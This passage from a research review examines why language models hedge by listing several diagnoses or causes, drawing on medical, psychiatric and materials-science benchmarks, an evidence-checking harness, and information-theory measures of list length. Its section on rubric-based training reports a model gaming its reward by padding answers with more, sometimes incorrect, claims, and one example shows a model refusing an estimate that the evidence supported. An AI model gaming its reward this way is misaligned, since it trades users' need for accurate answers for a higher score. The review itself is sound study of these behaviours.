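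The trained Qwen model made the opposite error and missed almost half of the dangerous conditions. Many of these were still unconfirmed at admission. It found 85% of those with direct evidence, more than any other model. Training on recorded diagnoses rewards a model for leaving out anything unconfirmed, but emergency doctors have to raise such dangers before they can confirm them. A model can therefore produce lists of reasonable average length and still be unsafe. Li and colleagues suggest letting systems mark a diagnosis as suspected and giving them credit for it in scoring.

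In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) tested four models (MedGemma-27B, Sabiá-4, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), all well behind today's best, on 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. When asked for possible diagnoses, the models had a recall of around 0.8 but an F1 of only 0.20 to 0.27. This is weak evidence of hedging, because the prompt asked for a list and another language model wrote the reference lists.

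The recommended tests are better evidence of over-listing, since the models decided how many to order. The case reports documented 6.6 tests on average. Only o3-mini recommended fewer, at 5.6. MedGemma-27B averaged 10.3, DeepSeek-R1 13.6, and Sabiá-4 19.1, almost three times the documented number. Sabiá-4 and o3-mini still had almost the same F1, about 0.08. Souza and colleagues point out that a patient may have to pay for every extra test.

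### Cases with and without the deciding fact

Hospital records don't record which alternative diagnoses were reasonable at the time. *MentalBench* avoids this problem by building its psychiatric cases from explicit diagnostic rules. A psychiatrist helped to turn the criteria for 23 disorders into a network of symptoms, minimum durations and exclusions, including the facts that separate one disorder from another. Language models then wrote the patients' stories using facts selected from this network.

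Two of the stories describe a nurse who has been depressed for two months, believes she has a special gift and notices a smell that nobody else can detect. In one, the belief and the smell are there every day, whatever her mood, and the correct diagnosis is schizophrenia. In the other, they disappear on her rare good days, and the correct diagnosis is major depression with psychotic features. If a story didn't mention good days, both diagnoses would remain possible.

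Each case comes with four options and an instruction to choose one or more. Two disorders are correct in the ambiguous cases, which leave out the deciding fact, and only one is correct in the clear cases, which include it.

This design isolates over-inclusion. In a clear case, the deciding fact has excluded the rival disorder, so naming it is an error no matter who judges it. The reference answer comes from the same rules that determine what the evidence supports, so unlike a billing record, it can't omit a reasonable alternative. The ambiguous and clear cases involve the same pairs of easily confused disorders, so no fixed habit, such as always naming two, does well on both.

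The table shows the six models for which *MentalBench* reports precision and recall. Each clear case has only one correct diagnosis, so recall on these cases is the share in which the model named it. The last column is recall minus the share in which the model named only the correct diagnosis. This is roughly the share in which it named the correct diagnosis and at least one wrong one.

| Model | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: exactly the right two | Clear: precision | Clear: recall | Clear: right one plus a wrong one |
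|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 53% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.96 | 78% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 54% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.69 | 35% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 22% | 0.77 | 0.94 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 15% | 0.82 | 0.93 | 18% |

All six models almost always included the correct diagnosis in the clear cases, but the three that anyone can download usually added a wrong one too. Gemma 3 27B gave the correct diagnosis alone in only 9% of clear cases. The three proprietary models added wrong diagnoses much less often, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an excluded disorder in nearly one in five clear cases.

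In ambiguous cases, the proprietary models had the opposite problem and listed too few disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost always right in what it named, with a precision of 0.96, but it usually named only one of the two disorders that the evidence allowed. GPT-5-mini under-listed even more, giving both disorders in just 9% of ambiguous cases, though it got 78% of the clear cases exactly right. On average, the downloadable models tested scored 23 percentage points higher on ambiguous cases than on clear ones, while the proprietary models scored 40 points lower.

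Overall, models over-diagnose clear cases and under-diagnose ambiguous ones, but the two errors are strongest in different models. All the models' lists barely change when the deciding fact is present. A model that followed the evidence would give two diagnoses in nearly every ambiguous case and in almost no clear one. For each model in the table, the share of clear cases with an unwanted extra diagnosis is about as high as the share of ambiguous cases with the right pair, or higher. In ambiguous cases, the models also gave some pairs that included a wrong disorder, so their lists may have shortened slightly when the fact was present, but by far less than they should have.

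A further experiment on the clear cases tested whether the models didn't know the diagnostic rules. All of them did well when the prompt told them to choose exactly one answer, but much worse when it told them to choose one or more, or all that applied. The models could evidently pick out the best diagnosis but had trouble deciding whether the second-best also belonged in the answer. Telling them to give one answer removes that decision but doesn't make them better at it, and would guarantee an incomplete answer in every ambiguous case.

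Some caution is warranted because the cases are synthetic, choosing among four options is much easier than answering an open question, and a prompt that says "one or more" may itself encourage a second choice. Two experts rated a sample for diagnostic validity on a five-point scale and gave the ambiguous cases 4.20 and 4.02, compared with 4.70 and 4.61 for the clear ones. The evidence of over-diagnosis is therefore a little firmer than the evidence of under-diagnosis. All six models in the table have newer successors. The results show that a model can identify the right answer and still over-list, but they don't show how often current models do so.

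### When a model may give only one diagnosis

Limiting a model to one diagnosis prevents over-inclusion, but the model still has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment with 1,050 cases from published medical case reports. Its benchmark, MedEVM, reveals the evidence one item at a time, with about 26 items per case. After each item the model must either wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and its first choice is final. The test therefore measures premature commitment and needless waiting, but does not directly measure how many diagnoses a model would list.

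Each case has a sufficiency point, the first item at which the evidence rules out all nine rivals. It comes after about 21 items on average. Feng and colleagues had three language models locate this point separately and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 of the cases and judged 94% of them accurate.

The nine models tested were four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. Newer Kimi and Qwen models have since come out. The prompt told the models to wait until the evidence excluded all but one candidate, then answer immediately. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99.1% of cases. Kimi K2.5 did so in only 15.8%, but it, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gave no answer in 31% to 37% of cases, even after seeing all the evidence. Counting answers as timely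 if they came within two items of the point where the evidence became sufficient improved the figures somewhat but didn't change this pattern.

These early answers were mostly wrong, with accuracy ranging from 10% for Qwen3-8B to 47% for Qwen3.8-27B. Answering early isn't always bad, because a reader in a hurry may not need every rival excluded, but these models could have done far better by waiting for more evidence. When Feng and colleagues blocked every answer before the sufficiency point and let the models continue, accuracy on the same cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. A real system couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance where the sufficiency point is.

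Feng and colleagues also measured the probability models gave each diagnosis, using their internal scores for the ten answer letters. Models still waiting at the sufficiency point gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, so they had usually identified it by then, yet some kept waiting. When models answered, the probability of the correct diagnosis was often much lower, averaging 0.14 for Qwen3-8B.

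Models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning before each decision. In the seven models tested this way, the share of cases answered early rose to between 94% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Calibration also worsened in all seven, and the Qwen models became almost certain of diagnoses that were often wrong.

### Evidence that should make no difference

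Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the final probabilities. Feng and colleagues shuffled the items that came before the sufficiency point, which changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a model that stops early will have seen different evidence in each version. But when models reached the sufficiency point in both versions, they had received the same items and gave the candidates very similar probabilities, yet the outcome still differed in 6% to 21% of cases for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, reached that point too rarely to measure this.

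Repeating a finding could also change a model's response. Feng and colleagues added either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the weather, at the same stage of a case. Neither should change a diagnosis, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

They also added a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis to 318 cases, in a weak and a strong version. The models shifted a long way towards the wrong diagnosis, though some shift is reasonable because stronger evidence for a diagnosis should raise its probability. When the finding came early in the case, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than the weak one. When it came after the sufficiency point, where the other evidence had already excluded the wrong diagnosis, the strong version still made the models 4 to 18 percentage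 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first by the end of the case.

If irrelevant details can change whether a model commits to a diagnosis, they may also change which diagnoses it lists. An evaluator who sees a list grow or shrink should therefore repeat the test, changing only irrelevant details, before concluding that the model was responding to the evidence.

### Checking the evidence before an answer

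Feng and colleagues built a system called EVD-Harness to keep models from answering on weak evidence. It works in several steps:

1. A reference collection, drawn from other case reports, lists the findings that separate easily confused diseases. The system retrieves the relevant entries as evidence arrives.
2. The model uses these entries and the patient's record to propose a diagnosis or wait.
3. If it proposes a diagnosis, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. It must explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, and whether any missing information could change the choice.
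4. The review has to quote the patient's record, and the system checks that each quotation matches the record exactly. It submits the diagnosis only if the review approves and the quotations are genuine.

The table compares five models working alone with the same models inside the system. All figures are percentages of cases, and a case without an answer counts as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Answered too early | Never answered |
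|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

Every model became more accurate without answering earlier or leaving more cases unanswered. Reordering the evidence also changed the outcome far less often, in fewer than 5% of cases inside the system compared with 29% to 45% when the models worked alone.

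The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Kimi K2.6 working alone answered too early in 17.0% of cases in the first experiment and 49.6% in this one, so the starting point can vary a great deal. Most of Claude's large improvement also didn't come from checking evidence. On a subset of 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when Feng and colleagues just changed how the system handled its responses and showed it only its last two actions. Adding the reference collection and the review raised it to 86.5%. Claude's main problem in this test was that it kept waiting, and much of that came from how the conversation was set up.

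For the other four models, the reference collection and the review do account for the gains. Removing the collection lowered accuracy more, by 9 to 14.5 percentage points across the five models, compared with 3.5 to 9 for removing the review. Without the review, models almost always gave an answer, but more of those answers came too early.

On a set of medical questions that give the full case at once, all five models did best with the reference collection and no review. Adding the review lowered their accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. Waiting could not help because no more evidence was coming, and the test counted every diagnosis the review held back as an error.

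## Why models list several causes

A few examples that contain no information about the patient can cut a model's list by half, so missing evidence can't fully explain long lists. Other possible causes are a tendency to accept anything plausible, habits learned from medical and technical writing, the wording of the request, training that rewards coverage, and how models represent uncertainty internally. Several of these could contribute at once, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

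### Accepting what is plausible

A cause is plausible if it would produce what someone observed, and supported if the evidence also makes it probable compared with its rivals. In Bayes' rule, plausibility depends mostly on the likelihood, and support depends on the posterior. An expired certificate would certainly stop the checkout, but so would the other four causes, and the probability that the certificate has expired is only 0.15. A model that checks only whether each cause could explain the failure will name all five.

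The best evidence for this explanation comes from *FrontierMat*, the October 2026 materials benchmark by Chen and colleagues, though it tests how well models predict experimental results, a task related to diagnosis but not the same. In 232 of its 330 problems, the model has to select every statement that fits the study, and the prompt says that more than one is correct.

One problem describes an experiment that pushed silicone oil through layers of glass fabric, with and without a screen to spread the flow. A model correctly selected the statements that permeability stayed about constant as pressure rose with the screen in place, and that denser fabric was less permeable. It also incorrectly selected a plausible statement that permeability rose with pressure without the screen, when the study had found that it fell.

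Of the wrong answers that five general-purpose models gave to these problems, 49% contained every correct statement plus at least one unsupported one. If two of four options are correct, only 3 of the 14 possible wrong answers (21%) fit this pattern, so random choice would produce it less often. The models usually recognised the correct statements but also selected unsupported ones. A larger share of the wrong answers, 83%, included at least one unsupported statement, but this figure is less informative because random choice would produce about the same result (12 of 14, or 86%).

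The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 selected an average of 3.03 statements per problem, when an average of 2.33 were correct. Four of the five general-purpose models selected all the correct statements plus extras on 35% to 49% of the problems, but GPT-6-Astra did so on only 19%. It left out correct statements more often, on 30%. A strict standard of support can therefore also produce errors. In a problem about a copper composite, GPT-6-Astra calculated one contribution to the material's strength but refused to estimate the total, objecting that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". The study had measured a strength that made one of those comparisons correct.

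Chen and colleagues conclude that models endorse what is plausible instead of what the study observed. The over-selection is well measured, but this explanation is an inference. The wrong options were all meant to be mistakes that a competent researcher could make, so any wrong choice would be a plausible one. The models' shared mistakes are somewhat better evidence. All five models failed 129 of the problems, and on 81 of those at least three gave the same wrong answer. Some wrong options evidently attract many models, although an error in the reference answer would also lead models to agree on an answer marked wrong.

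A model that Chen and colleagues trained on materials research gave a complete answer but added extra items on only 5% of the problems. Its training included questions with a true-or-false judgment and supporting evidence for every option, which should help if models struggle to tell plausible answers from supported ones. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model added extra items before this training, so the low rate can't be attributed to the training.

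A direct test would be to add clearly implausible options. If models selected those as often as the plausible ones, the plausibility explanation would be wrong, and a tendency to select about three options would explain the results better. Another test would be to present each option separately and ask whether the evidence supports it. If a model judged the options correctly one by one but still selected too many when shown them together, it would not be confusing plausibility with support.

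### Habits of format

Doctors write differential diagnoses, which list the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, and troubleshooting guides list possible causes of a fault. A model trained on such texts could learn that a diagnosis is usually a list of a certain length. If so, the length of its list should depend more on the kind of text it is producing than on the evidence in the case.

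The early study *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* found signs of this when it tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 40 published hospital cases. Researchers asked the model for a differential diagnosis in each case. The lists averaged seven conditions but ranged from three to 12, and their length "appeared random". Only 17 lists included the final diagnosis. When the researchers then asked for the single most likely condition, the model chose the correct one in 11 of those 17 cases. The model is now very old, and the remark about length is an impression rather than a measured relationship.

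People can have similar habits. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, participants who had to write down alternative diagnoses listed 3.72 on average, with no reliable difference in number between easy and difficult cases. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, however, physicians recorded only 1.27 alternatives on average, and more when they were less certain. Medical writing probably contains some lists of a customary length and some that reflect real doubt, and a model could imitate either.

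The strongest experimental evidence that long lists are a habit is how much Claude Opus 4.8's lists shrank when Li and colleagues showed it short sample answers. This isn't proof, because the samples also indicated what sort of answer the reader wanted, and a good diagnostician would shorten a list for a reader who dislikes false leads.

To test whether list length depends on habit or on the penalties for errors, an evaluator could show a model examples with long lists and examples with short ones, while stating the same penalties for missed and false diagnoses. If habit determines the length, the model's lists should be longer after long examples and shorter after short ones, despite the stated penalties. If their length stays the same, that would be evidence against the habit explanation. The effect of short examples has been measured, but it is still a conjecture that the habit comes from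 medical and technical texts.

### The wording of the request

A worried patient and a doctor may describe the same illness very differently. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect a model's diagnoses. They took 2,697 questions patients had sent to an online medical service and had a language model rewrite each one as a short clinical summary. The rewriting removed emotional language, irrelevant details and mixed requests, such as a plea for reassurance alongside a question about treatment. They also compared the medical facts in each summary with those in the original.

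Three language models drew up the reference lists used to score the answers. The lists cover plausible, highly likely and dangerous conditions for each patient, and include only those that at least two models agreed on. Coverage is recall against one of these lists. Each arrow in the table goes from the patient's own wording to the rewritten version.

| Respondent | Diagnoses named | Coverage of highly likely conditions (%) | Coverage of dangerous conditions (%) |
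|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.53 → 3.76 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 32.6 → 26.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.48 → 3.42 | 74.3 → 50.8 | 44.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.62 → 3.58 | 67.9 → 54.5 | 34.0 → 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.63 → 3.50 | 65.5 → 50.1 | 33.3 → 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.73 → 3.55 | 65.2 → 47.0 | 27.4 → 24.9 |
| Physicians (patient's wording only) | 2.18 | 41.3 | 16.7 |

All five models gave shorter lists after the rewriting, and GPT-5-mini's shrank by more than half. The medical facts were meant to stay the same, so the wording must have caused most of the change. But the shorter lists missed more of the likely and dangerous conditions.

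The share of named diagnoses that were plausible rose for every model, from 78.1% to 87.9% for GPT-5-mini and by about two percentage points for the others. But most of the names removed in the rewriting were plausible. GPT-5-mini went from about 5.8 plausible names per answer to 3.0, so roughly 2.8 of the 4.1 names it dropped were plausible. For the other models, about three-quarters of the dropped names were. The reference lists don't establish whether the answers should have included those names.

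An important confound in the experiment is that every rewritten question had to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and could not ask for a list of possibilities. A patient who asks what might be wrong invites several answers, so a model that gives fewer answers to the rewritten question may just be following the request. The result is good evidence that wording changes how many diagnoses a model lists, but weaker evidence that an anxious tone makes it hedge.

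Li, Sanchez and colleagues also rewrote only some features at a time. Changing only the content, for instance by removing irrelevant details, made little difference. Changing the tone or the format had a larger effect, and changing both had the largest. Repeating the experiment with the same final question in every version would show how much of these effects remains. If the lists of causes then had the same length, tone and irrelevant details could not explain over-inclusion.

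Even when explicitly asked for the most likely diagnosis, the model named about three and a half on average, which fits the idea that listing several is a formatting habit. Some of these were probably alternatives mentioned after a clear first choice. The counting method could also exaggerate the number, since a worked example in the evaluation instructions lists a heart attack and the specific type of heart attack as separate diagnoses.

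Two clinicians reviewed the reference lists for 50 questions and agreed that 20% of them were missing a dangerous condition, though they rarely agreed that one should be removed. These omissions affect the exact coverage figures more than the comparison between wordings, since both versions of a question had the same reference lists.

Li, Sanchez and colleagues suggest that models expand their lists "to hedge uncertainty and appear comprehensive". Their experiment shows that the same case can get a longer or shorter list depending on how someone asks about it, but it doesn't test that explanation.

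### Scores and raters that reward coverage

Suppose an evaluator gives a diagnosis one point each for mentioning the release, the database and the certificate, but deducts nothing for a false cause. The penalty C is then zero, and so is the inclusion threshold C ÷ (B + C). Naming any cause that might earn a point therefore raises the expected score. A model trained to raise this score would learn to name them all, even though an engineer would have to check each one.

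Several medical scoring schemes tend to favor inclusive lists of diagnoses. The rubric proposed by Jiang and colleagues gives its lowest marks for such a list to answers that miss a critical condition or omit an important alternative. List length matters only at a higher mark, which requires "breadth-appropriate" diagnoses. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) used a comprehensiveness scale that gave its top mark to a list containing all reasonable candidates.

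Other grading schemes limit the advantage of a long list. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), an answer that included all the critical diagnoses could get the best grade for completeness even if it also included an irrelevant one. But each model had to give exactly four alternatives, so it could not improve its grade by adding a fifth.

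Scores like these can cause over-inclusion only if they, or similar ones, shape a model's training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way, rewarding it for meeting written criteria in its answers to medical and science questions. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that penalise unwanted content.

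A panel of three stronger models compared a model's answers before and after medical training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the written criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

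The incentive explanation predicts this, but Mahmoud and colleagues say that their analysis of the criteria is correlational. They didn't train a second model with heavier penalties for unwanted content to see whether its answers stayed short. They also counted claims of every kind rather than just possible causes, and used a much weaker model than today's best.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closer to that missing comparison. Its medical training runs used either a yes-or-no score or a three-state score for each criterion. The yes-or-no runs earned higher rewards in training but scored lower on medical tests in a matched comparison (49.26 against 51.51). The full method, which used the three-state score, also gave the shortest answers of the variants tested. A plausible reason is that under yes-or-no scoring, a model can earn credit by mentioning more things, even if some are unsupported.

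Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers, can also make lists longer or shorter. The small Qwen model trained on recorded emergency diagnoses gave lists about as short as the hospital's. This result doesn't show which rewards made commercial models list as many causes as they do.

Human or automated raters could have the same effect if they preferred longer lists of causes, but there is no direct evidence that they do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a preference for list formatting that might contribute. They rewrote answers to change one feature at a time and compared people's choices with those of models used as raters. The model raters preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. In a widely used training dataset, people chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the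 two answers had that formatting.

A preference for numbered lists is about layout, since a list can contain the same information as a sentence. A closer parallel to over-inclusion is what Bharadwaj and colleagues call vagueness, a preference for many unspecific claims over a few specific ones. The model raters favoured vague answers much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in over half of the comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties because they are harder to prove wrong. A long list of causes is also hard to prove wrong, but the experiment didn't include one.

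The closest direct evidence, however, suggests that experts don't always reward longer lists. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018) tested a diagnostic system built by the company Babylon, which was not a language model. Doctors rated its lists without knowing whether a person or the system had written them. When the researchers changed the system's internal thresholds, the ratings from two general practitioners improved markedly, which "anecdotally" suggested that they preferred more concise lists. The published version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, explains that a list could get the lowest rating either for omitting the most important conditions or for including completely unrelated ones. Two doctors are a tiny sample, and both worked for the company.

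Other ratings are hard to interpret. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, lists from five models scored higher for comprehensiveness than those from emergency physicians. DeepSeek-V3 got the top mark in 86.4% of cases and the physicians in 40.9%. But the models may have scored higher because they included important conditions that the physicians left out, so the ratings don't show that the raters liked extra diagnoses regardless of their importance.

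An evaluator could test this directly by taking a good list, adding two causes that the evidence doesn't support, and asking raters which version they prefer. If the raters consistently chose the shorter list, and models trained on their choices still listed too many causes, rater preference could not be the explanation. *ConRub-Med* gives one reason to expect mixed results, because the model it used to compare answers chose the longer one and the shorter one 60 times each.

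### How models represent uncertainty

A model might also list several causes to express uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found this kind of behaviour in 14 models, all now old. They asked questions that could be answered in a few words and told the models to use a single phrase if possible, but some answers still named several possibilities. For example, a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear. The correct answer was bunny costumes.

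Zhang and colleagues found that longer answers were usually less accurate and tended to be more uncertain, as calculated from the models' word probabilities or from disagreement between repeated answers. This links uncertainty to long answers but not specifically to lists, since an answer could also be long because it repeated the question or added details. If lists followed uncertainty closely, they should shrink when a deciding fact removes the doubt, but in the psychiatric cases they were only slightly shorter with such a fact than without it.

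*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) examines the internals of Qwen3-4B to find the source of uncertain wording. The researchers gave the model 450 short stories about hidden objects. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. The stamp is certainly in the yellow case if the story rules out the other two, but only might be there if the story rules out just the black one. The model completed a sentence about the stamp, and the researchers checked whether it used a word like "is" or one like "might".

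When the answer was uncertain, the model still worded its answer as certain in 14% of stories. It wrongly gave a definite answer in 27% when "I don't know" was an option, and it gave the maximum rating in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, and looked for features that make the model more likely to use words expressing certainty or uncertainty. Words expressing uncertainty depended on a small, specific group of features, while words expressing certainty came from many features that were active in both kinds of story. The researchers describe certainty as the default and uncertainty as an override.

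They tested this by changing the features while the model was writing. In 34 stories where the model had wrongly expressed certainty, strengthening the 20 most important uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected the wording in 32. Suppressing the same features in stories it had answered correctly reduced its use of appropriate uncertain wording from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top certainty features had no effect, and neither did changing random features. This is causal evidence, which the other explanations mostly lack.

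The same features affected abstention, though less strongly. Strengthening them changed 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers to "I don't know". Doing so had almost no effect on the numerical ratings, where only one of 241 overconfident scores dropped below 5. The same internal change can therefore affect closely related ways of expressing doubt very differently.

The result would need testing before being extended to lists, because the model had to complete a sentence about one case and never had the opportunity to list the remaining ones. It could have expressed the same knowledge as "the stamp is in the yellow or the white case", which names two possibilities in certain wording. The study explains verbal hedges better than list hedges. It also used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

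*Green Shielding* provides weak evidence that listing more diagnoses and expressing uncertainty are connected. GPT-5-mini gave the longest lists in response to patients' own wording and also expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis most often, in 94.6% of answers compared with 59% to 68% for the other models. When the questions were rewritten, Claude Haiku 4.5 named fewer diagnoses, and the share of its answers that expressed uncertainty fell from 68.3% to 22.8%. But the new wording could have affected each separately.

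Researchers could strengthen the uncertainty features during a diagnostic task and count the causes the model lists. If the model wrote "might" more often but listed the same number of causes, these features would not explain why it hedges by listing several. If it also listed more causes, the lists and the verbal hedges would share at least part of their mechanism.

### Long lists in one task, early commitment in another

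A tendency to accept what is plausible predicts both long lists of causes and early commitment to one diagnosis, whereas a default towards certainty predicts only early commitment. A low standard of support lets a model include too many causes when it can list several, and stop at the first reasonable candidate when it can give only one diagnosis and the evidence arrives gradually. This fits Qwen3-8B, which almost always answered too early in the test that revealed medical evidence one item at a time.

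A low standard of support explains Claude Opus 4.8's behavior much less well. The model gave long lists of emergency diagnoses, but when it worked alone in the gradual test, it usually gave no diagnosis. A low standard should have made it answer early. The set-up of the conversation caused much of the waiting, which suggests that the form of the task mattered more than any fixed standard.

Format habits and the wording of the request can explain such differences between tasks more easily. A model may give a list because it was asked for possible diagnoses, or one name because it was asked for the diagnosis, even when the evidence calls for something else. *Green Shielding* supports this most directly, because models named fewer conditions when the question changed but the medical facts stayed the same.

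Training could also produce both errors if it rewarded different tasks differently. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that when a reward depends only on whether the final answer matches, guessing an answer and checking it always scores better than giving up. A model trained with that reward on single-answer questions, and rewarded for coverage on open ones, could learn to guess on single-answer questions and list several answers on open ones. Neither part of this explanation has been tested on diagnosis.

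An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by giving a model the same evidence with different instructions. The instructions could ask for one cause or for as many as the evidence supports, and state a high or low penalty for each false cause. If habit is responsible, the number of causes should vary with the format requested but little with the penalty. If the model has trouble recognising whether the evidence supports a cause, it should also overrate weak causes when it judges them one at a time.

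## How a list spreads an answer across scenarios

A list loses information when it names several causes and leaves the reader to choose between them. Information is also lost when a model gives the same list for different faults, and when an evaluator adds up the causes named in many answers.

### Within one case

Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message tells its recipient, can put a number on the loss. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p. An event with an even chance has a surprise of one bit, and a certain event has none. The average surprise over all the possible causes is the entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is before learning the true cause:

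entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all causes)

Five equally likely causes have an entropy of 2.32 bits. The checkout's original probabilities have a slightly lower entropy, 2.10 bits, because the release is already the most likely cause.

Now take *n* equally likely causes and an answer that correctly narrows them down to an unranked list of *k*. The entropy falls from log₂ *n* to log₂ *k*, so the answer conveys log₂(*n*/*k*) bits. With five causes, that gives:

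| Causes named | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 |

Adding a second name reduces the information in an answer by one bit, and a list of four names conveys only about a seventh as much information as a single name.

Ranking the causes or giving their probabilities can restore some of the information lost in a list. For example, a model might always name all five possible causes. In half of its cases, the evidence gives one cause a probability of 0.60 and the others 0.10 each, while in the other half all five stay at 0.20. An unranked list gives the reader no information. If the model puts its best guess first, that guess is right 40% of the time and each of the other causes 15%, so a reader who knows these rates gets 0.15 bits per answer on average. If the model states calibrated probabilities, the reader gets 0.28 bits, because the probabilities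 also show which cases have a leading cause and which don't.

The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how much it conveys, and so is the uncertainty that remains. The log entry that raised the certificate's probability from 0.15 to 0.35 reduced the entropy only from 2.10 to 2.08 bits. Yet the engineer learned something, since the certificate replaced the release as the favourite. Benish measures such information by comparing the new probabilities with the old:

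information = sum of new p × log₂(new p ÷ old p) over all causes

For the log entry, this comes to 0.17 bits.

The number of bits in a message doesn't depend on what is at stake. Benish notes that the news that a patient with an even chance of survival has died contains as much information as the result of a coin toss. So bits can measure how much information a list gives its reader, but they can't replace the inclusion threshold in deciding how long the list should be.

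### Probabilities over a fixed list

Stated probabilities help only if they reflect the evidence. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, in October 2026. A decision model receives a list of choices and returns only a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. The tasks, none of which involved diagnosis, were to choose tools for a request, passages that help to answer a question, and articles of a human rights convention that were violated in a case.

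When Munot offered five identical copies of a correct choice, each copy should have received an equal share of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for the other two models, which mostly favoured the first copy. When several different choices were correct, the average gap between the highest and lowest was 55 to 74 points.

Correct choices can differ in relevance, so some gap between them is reasonable, but a gap this large could lead a reader to dismiss a true cause when two faults act together. If the release and the database overload together brought down the checkout, a model might give the release 0.80 and the overload 0.10. A reader with a threshold of 0.2 would then drop the overload.

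A fixed list also cannot include a cause that nobody thought of. Munot removed every correct choice from some of the lists. Jev and Liquid d1 still answered all of them, while GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 46% of the lists made up of unrelated choices. When the models did answer, they gave their top choice an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and task, although it was always wrong.

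Munot then added "none of the above", which was now the only correct answer. The models chose it in 93% to 100% of lists when the other choices were unrelated to the question, but in only 7% to 37% in the legal cases, where the other choices were much harder to dismiss. A list of possible causes is more like the legal lists, because most of its wrong entries are plausible. Adding "some other cause" to such a list may therefore help little.

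Even a long list can miss the cause. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a diagnostic system called DecompRCA used a program to choose up to 15 candidates for a language model to rank. The list included the root cause in only 57.8% of cases, so even perfect ranking could not have made the model right more often than that.

### The same list for different faults

A hypothetical test set has 100 failed checkouts, 20 from each of the five causes. Model A always answers that the cause is the release, the database, the certificate or the network. Model B always names one cause. It is right 60 times, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong causes.

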